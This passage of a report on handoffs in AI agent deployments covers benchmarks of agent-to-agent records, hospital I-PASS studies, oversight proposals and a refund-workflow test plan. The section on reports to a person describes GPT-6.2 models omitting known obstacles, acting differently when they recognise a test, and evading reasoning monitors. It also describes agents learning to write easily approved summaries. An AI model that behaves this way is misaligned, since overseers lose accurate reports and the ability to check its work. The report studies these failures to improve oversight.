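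Each task ran only once in each arrangement, and the costs depend on the companies' prices. There was an exception for Claude on the hardest tasks, where switching to the stronger model with a summary or no record cost less than using the stronger model throughout and made up 65% to 74% of the difference in quality. That result is based on about 24 tasks per comparison.

### Where a fuller record helps

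KC and Budathoki's receivers did best with the full log, but Ganz and colleagues' stronger models did worse with it than without it. One likely reason is the difference in ability. KC and Budathoki used three fairly small models of similar size, so a receiver had less to lose by following its predecessor's reasoning. They also told every receiver to treat the record as historical evidence and check it against the code. Neither study varied both factors, so it isn't clear how much each mattered.

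The content of the record matters too. Ganz and colleagues ran a smaller test on questions that require long web searches. When the cheaper GPT model handed its full record to the stronger one, the stronger model made up 95.8% of the difference in quality, far more than in coding. Much of a search record is evidence the agent has found, which can be useful even to a more capable model. But the switch cost more than discarding the search and starting again.

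In another test, a simulated user gradually revealed a task's requirements. Switching to the stronger Claude model made up 86% of the difference, while switching to the cheaper one made up 31%. Here the order mattered because only the model working at the end knew the whole task.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, examined which facts the agent taking over needs when there is room for only a short record. Their benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and compares two records of the same length. One is the most recent part of the transcript, word for word. The other is a **structured state**, in which a separate model organises the relevant facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. Six models each took over from the same earlier work.

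In 300 tasks, a coding agent took ten steps, and then the receiver had to identify the files and lines relevant to the problem. Li and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for omitting relevant lines and for including irrelevant ones. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 with the recent transcript and from 0.19 to 0.26 with the structured state. The structured state probably led to better scores because it kept, on average, 93.0% of the relevant file locations the first agent had come across, while the recent transcript kept 12.6%. Even the better scores were low, because the receiver could know the right file without knowing which lines mattered.

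The other 739 tasks tested whether the receiver could continue a conversation, a customer's order or a report on unfinished coding work. For example, a customer might keep a chosen plan but change the region it applied to, and the receiver had to preserve the choice while using the new region. These are the shares of tasks in which GPT-5.4 met every requirement:

| What the receiver got | Every requirement met |
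|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

All six receivers did better with the full history than with the structured state, so shortening the record hurt performance. But GPT-5.4 still failed 42% of the tasks with the full history. The history contained the events, but the model had to work out which facts still held and what remained to be done. When the researchers supplied this information, most of the failures disappeared. In Endsley's terms, the full history helped with perception more than with comprehension.

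The advantage of structured state over the recent transcript may depend on how success is measured. Structured state raised the share of fully successful tasks by 7 to 12 percentage points for all six receivers. But when Li and colleagues also required the receiver to report an order's status correctly in a particular field, five of the six did 4 to 10 points worse with structured state than with the transcript, although only one of those differences was statistically clear. A company that relies on exact order statuses could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that mainly needs the agent to remember a customer's choices. The researchers also used synthetic tasks and selected ones that required knowledge of the earlier work, so records probably mattered more than they would in an ordinary mix of tasks.

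An agent can repeat an action even when the record it receives shows that the action is complete. In 19 tasks, the first agent had already updated a customer's address, and both the structured state and the recent transcript included this fact. Receivers with the structured state repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs, while those with the recent transcript never did. Both repetitions occurred in the same task, so this is weak evidence against structured records. Repeating an address update is harmless, but the same mistake with a refund would pay the customer twice.

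### Obstacles left out of the report to a person

An agent's final handoff is often its report to the person who gave it the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, behaved about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

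OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Its summary describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). "Known" means that the models had encountered the obstacles and left them out, rather than failing to notice them.

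Suppose a manager asks an agent to update a sales report, but one region's file is missing. The agent uses last quarter's figures for that region and reports that the update is finished. In Sun and colleagues' example, the executor could at least read that approval was missing. The manager has no such clue and would have to compare the report with a log of the agent's actions to find the problem. If she sends the report to the finance department, staff there will have even less reason to suspect that one region's figures are out of date.

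OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests the models can often report obstacles when instructed to. The instructions also improve the report itself, whereas Sun and colleagues' authorisation check changed only what the receiver did with a damaged record. But some omissions remain, and a company that builds its own agent on the same models can't assume that Codex's instructions will apply to its agent.

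The tests may also understate the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If the model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will omit more of them in ordinary work than the results suggest. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for reasons like this. Monitoring the model's written reasoning could reveal obstacles that its report omits, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

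## Designing and testing the handoffs in an AI agent deployment

The laboratory experiments on AI agents show that a better record can prevent mistakes. The best evidence that people can fix handoffs in everyday work comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to colleagues at the end of each shift.

### The I-PASS studies of hospital shift changes

I-PASS is a checklist for these handoffs. Each letter stands for something the two doctors must cover, and most of it carries over to the refund workflow:

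| Part | In the hospital | For a refund |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How sick the patient is | How much could go wrong if the shop pays |
| **P**atient summary | Events before admission, treatment so far and current plans | The order, the complaint and any earlier promises |
| **A**ction list | What the next doctor has to do | Get the return scan |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | If nothing comes back within two weeks, refuse the refund |
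| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The clerk states what must happen before payment |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The checklist was one of seven elements. Residents (doctors in specialist training) also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, then watched handoffs and gave feedback. A publicity campaign encouraged everyone to keep using the method.

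The researchers counted errors in 5,516 admissions during the six months before the programme. They spent six months introducing it, then counted errors in 5,224 admissions during the same months of the following year.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors that did no harm | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Injuries from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

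Errors fell by 23% and the injuries they caused by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so something else that improved during the year could explain part of the fall. The researchers point out that injuries unrelated to errors stayed about the same, which makes a general improvement in patients' health a less likely explanation. The nurses who searched the records for errors knew whether the programme had started. Two doctors who did not know this then classified each incident, but they saw only the incidents the nurses had found.

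The results also varied between hospitals. At their earlier error rates, the nine hospitals would have had about 1,260 errors in the second period instead of 981. The two hospitals with the highest starting rates account for about two thirds of that difference. In the other seven, errors fell by about 12%. Unusually high rates often fall on their own, so the overall 23% reduction may be too optimistic for a typical hospital. At three hospitals, errors did not fall significantly, although handoffs improved at all nine.

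The same team later took the programme to 32 hospitals and to doctors who treat adults. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) report that the share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. Residents reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs. This evidence is weaker than the first study's because it relies on residents' own reports, and only 59% of the surveys came back. The reduction was not statistically significant in community hospitals. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although a separate team analysed the data.

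Other studies give stronger evidence that the programme improves handoffs than that it helps patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. An audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found improvement in every part of the checklist.

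A company that uses AI agents might get much less benefit if it copied only the five headings. The hospitals also trained the people on both sides, watched real handoffs and made the receiver respond, and the studies can't show which of these changes mattered most.

### Merging a worker's notes with the system's log

I-PASS still depends on the sender to remember what matters. Bishop and colleagues tried to reduce that burden by having software combine the sender's notes with the computer's log.

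Thirteen students each played a game on a map resembling a hospital floor. They had ten minutes to fetch supplies and carry messages for five patients, which was not enough time to finish. They then wrote a report for whoever would continue. The log recorded where they went and what they delivered, but not what the characters told them.

The software extracted facts from both sources and recorded whether each one came from the log, the student or both. It flagged contradictions and removed outdated facts, such as a patient's need for medicine that the student had since delivered. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote the new report.

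The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save the next player, and how much its false statements would cost. The table gives medians in units based on the effort of searching the map:

| Report | Searching saved | Cost of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 159 | 136 |
| Log only | Significantly less than the merged report | 0 |
| Both sources, merged by the software | 549 | 46 |
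| Both sources, given to the model in one prompt | No significant difference from the merged report | 180 |

Students often misremembered names and places. The software could correct these mistakes only if the log contained the right answer, so adding the students' notes made the report more useful but less reliable than the log alone.

The advantage over a single prompt disappeared with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which did at least as well with both sources and one prompt as it did with the merged facts. Accuracy is therefore no longer a strong reason to build the extra software, but a company might still want it so that an auditor can trace each statement to its source.

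No one continued the game from any of these reports, so the savings are estimates. The software kept a record of where each fact came from, but the reports did not show it. On average, about a third of each student's report was advice, such as which patient to deal with first, and neither the software nor the scoring gave it much weight.

A refund form could label each statement with its source, such as "warehouse record" for "no return scan" and "customer's message" for "replacement promised". The clerk would then know that the second statement needs checking.

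### Proposals for the person who oversees an agent

A good record is of little use to someone who can't act on it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight: people must know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Passi and Singh found that companies tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easy to build, and neglect to help people understand the agent and see what it is doing.

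More information does not necessarily help people observe what agents are doing. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A person would have had to read all of them to check how the agents reached the answer. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that matter for the task.

Checking the answer alone can also mislead. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's test, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they examined the method.

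Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more concerned with what oversight does to people over time. They extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible vicious circle. If a company trains its agent on people's approvals, tired reviewers may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Their paper lists many countermeasures, including these:

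| Measure | How a shop could apply it |
|---|---|
| Commit first | The clerk records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Gate the action | The payment waits until someone verifies the return |
| Limit autonomy | The agent can fill in forms but can't approve refunds |
| Review in batches | The clerk sees all the agent's work on a case together |
| Plant known errors | The shop checks whether clerks catch them |
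| Rotate the work | Clerks handle some cases without the agent |
| Separate the roles | Nobody who gains from a refund approves it |

Some of these measures can conflict with each other or with a good handoff. Batch review reduces interruptions, but a large batch could resemble the Citigroup pop-up that let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. Having the clerk commit to a decision first protects the clerk's independence, but it holds back part of what the agent has to pass on. A reasonable compromise is to show the facts and unsettled conditions first, and the recommendation only after the clerk has decided.

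A third proposal is to test the receiver's understanding. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) recommend that a team explain what it has taken on, apply that knowledge to a problem and identify what remains unclear before relying on a handover. They acknowledge that this takes time, and that someone can repeat information correctly without fully understanding it.

The proposals differ on why people should be involved. Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight because failure is a normal part of how agents work. Zhu and colleagues also consider tasks that AI does and checks better than people could. They argue that people should still understand such work, for example to decide what to ask for next, but that people can often learn while the AI carries on. Mitchell and colleagues put more emphasis on slowing people down at the moment of decision.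 For the clerk, the two approaches lead to the same design, because Zhu and colleagues also want production to wait when a decision requires understanding. The designs would differ for an engineer who needs to understand the refund software but doesn't approve payments.

None of these works measured whether its recommendations reduce errors. Passi and Singh base theirs largely on fieldwork in one laboratory, Mitchell and colleagues on a review of earlier research, and Zhu and colleagues on two hypothetical cases. The evidence for I-PASS, which makes receivers repeat the main points, is much better, but it covers only the complete programme and only doctors.

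### What commercial agents pass to a person

Customer service products already hand conversations from an agent to an employee. Zhu and colleagues describe what three of them pass on:

| Product | What the employee receives |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The conversation history and relevant data fields |
| Intercom Fin | The conversation, with an optional AI summary of what the agent tried |
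| Salesforce Agentforce, for email | The complete history in the same email thread |

These features spare customers from repeating themselves, but Zhu and colleagues found no evidence in the companies' documentation that the products check whether the employee has understood the case. A company that buys such a product has to test this itself.

### A test plan for the refund workflow

The plan below draws on these studies but is original to this report, and nobody has tried it in a real shop.

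The first task is to list the handoff points, including the one that appears when the payment system refuses to pay. Following AHRQ's rule, someone remains responsible for each case until the receiver accepts it. An agent or a payment system can't answer for a mistake, so the shop names a person:

| Handoff point | What must cross | Who is responsible until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to clerk | The facts and their sources, the agent's doubts, and all four fields of any binding condition | The manager who runs the agent |
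| Clerk to payment system | The approved amount, the clerk's limit and the status of the return | The clerk |
| Payment system to clerk, after a refusal | The reason, whether any money has moved, and the deadline | The payments manager |

The shop then plants faults and decides in advance what should happen:

| Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The missing return scan appears only in the remarks | The clerk holds the refund |
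| The customer mentions a promised replacement, but the form doesn't | The clerk finds out whether the shop has sent it |
| The order record is a day old and omits an earlier refund | The clerk updates the record and refuses to pay twice |
| The order database is unavailable | The agent reports that it could not look up the order |
| The amount rises from $180 to $215 after approval | The payment system refuses and returns the case |
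| Forty forms arrive ten minutes before the payment run | The clerk leaves unread cases for the next run |

The tests use invented customers and a copy of the payment system, so no real money moves. Clerks know that some cases are tests but not which ones. The shop mixes the faulty cases with ordinary ones and with valid refunds that look suspicious, because a clerk who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It assigns cases at random to the old or the new form during the same weeks, to avoid the main weakness of the I-PASS studies.

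The shop measures four things:

- **Detection rate:** the share of planted faults that the receiver notices before acting.
- **Time to understand:** the time from opening a case to correctly stating what must happen before payment. The first click is a poor substitute, just as touching the wheel does not show that a driver has understood the traffic. The shop asks for this statement in only a sample of cases, because the question itself makes people look harder.
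- **Wrong actions:** refunds paid when they should not have been, and valid refunds refused.
- **Queue length:** the number of cases waiting, and how long the oldest has waited.

A small test can give false confidence. If clerks catch all 60 planted faults, they could still miss nearly 5% of such faults in the long run. Planted faults are also more common than real ones, which may make clerks more alert than usual.

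### How every step can pass while the workflow fails

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop runs a test with 800 refunds, of which 100 lack a return scan. Half the refunds arrive at quiet times, when the clerk has two minutes for each. The other half arrive in bursts of forty, ten minutes before the payment run. The agent's form has no field for conditions that block payment, so the agent notes the missing scan in the remarks.

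| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent records the missing scan | 95% | 98% |
| The clerk decides correctly, given two minutes and a form marked "do not pay" | 95% | 97% |
| The payment system pays exactly what the clerk approved | 99% | 100% |
| **In the whole workflow, a missing scan stops the payment** | **95%** | **50%** |

If nothing were lost between steps, the first two results would imply that about 95% of these payments are stopped (0.98 × 0.97), but only half are. In the agent's test, the remark counted as a success, and the clerk's test used a clearer form and allowed more time than the real workflow does. The payment system correctly carried out the clerk's mistaken approvals.

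The four measures show where the problem lies:

| Measure | Quiet times | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scans detected | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Median time to understand a case | 45 seconds | Not reached in the 15 seconds available |
| Refunds paid without a scan | 10 | 40 |
| Valid refunds refused | 4 of 350 | 9 of 350 |
| Longest queue | 4 | 40 |

The remarks cause some failures even at quiet times, but most happen because the clerk has too little time. At 45 seconds each, she can understand only 13 of the forty cases before the payment run. The shop then tries two repairs, again with invented results:

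| Design | Stopped at quiet times | Stopped in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scan in the remarks | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Missing scan in a "do not pay" field | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Payment system checks the warehouse record itself | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The new field makes the condition easier to see but gives the clerk no more time. The automatic check works like Citigroup's hard limits, but it would not catch the promised replacement because the warehouse has no record of that promise. So the clerk still needs enough time to read the customer's message.

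### When to improve a handoff and when to remove it

Better handoffs take extra time. The I-PASS conversations got no longer, but the hospitals had to train hundreds of residents and have senior doctors observe them. In the shop, asking the clerk a 20-second question about each of 300 refunds a day would take 100 minutes, while asking only about the 30 with an unsettled condition would take 10. Letting unread cases wait would prevent rushed approvals, but in the example 27 of the 40 customers would get their money a day later.

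Extra warnings can also make clerks less attentive. If the agent marks every small doubt "do not pay", clerks will learn to override the mark, so the shop should reserve it for conditions that actually block payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. This may indicate fatigue, or that a clerk has become more skilled. Clerks who know that the shop times them may also leave forms open longer.

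Planted errors are a more direct test of attention, but they are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Clerks will have more reason to cooperate if the shop uses the results to improve forms and schedule breaks, not to rank employees. The shop also can't judge a design by clerks' satisfaction, since people may dislike the features that stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

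Sometimes it is better to remove the handoff. The return scan doesn't need to pass through the agent and the clerk when the payment system can read it from the warehouse record. Small refunds may not need a clerk at all. Suppose a minute of her time costs 50 cents and 1% of $15 refunds are mistaken. Even a perfect check would save only 15 cents per refund. The shop could pay these refunds automatically once the item is back, with a limit on each customer's total to stop anyone exploiting the rule with many small claims. This is less strict than the cliff-edge principle because it tolerates occasional cheap mistakes.

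Other cases should go to the clerk from the start. If a customer says the shop has already promised something, the agent's form may only delay a person reading the message. Similarly, in some of the coding experiments, starting again worked better than continuing another agent's work.

Removing the clerk also removes a chance for someone to notice that the agent has misunderstood the case. The shop can use the planted faults to measure how useful that chance is for each type of refund. If clerks catch mistakes that no automatic check would find, the shop has a reason to keep the handoff and pay for the time it takes.
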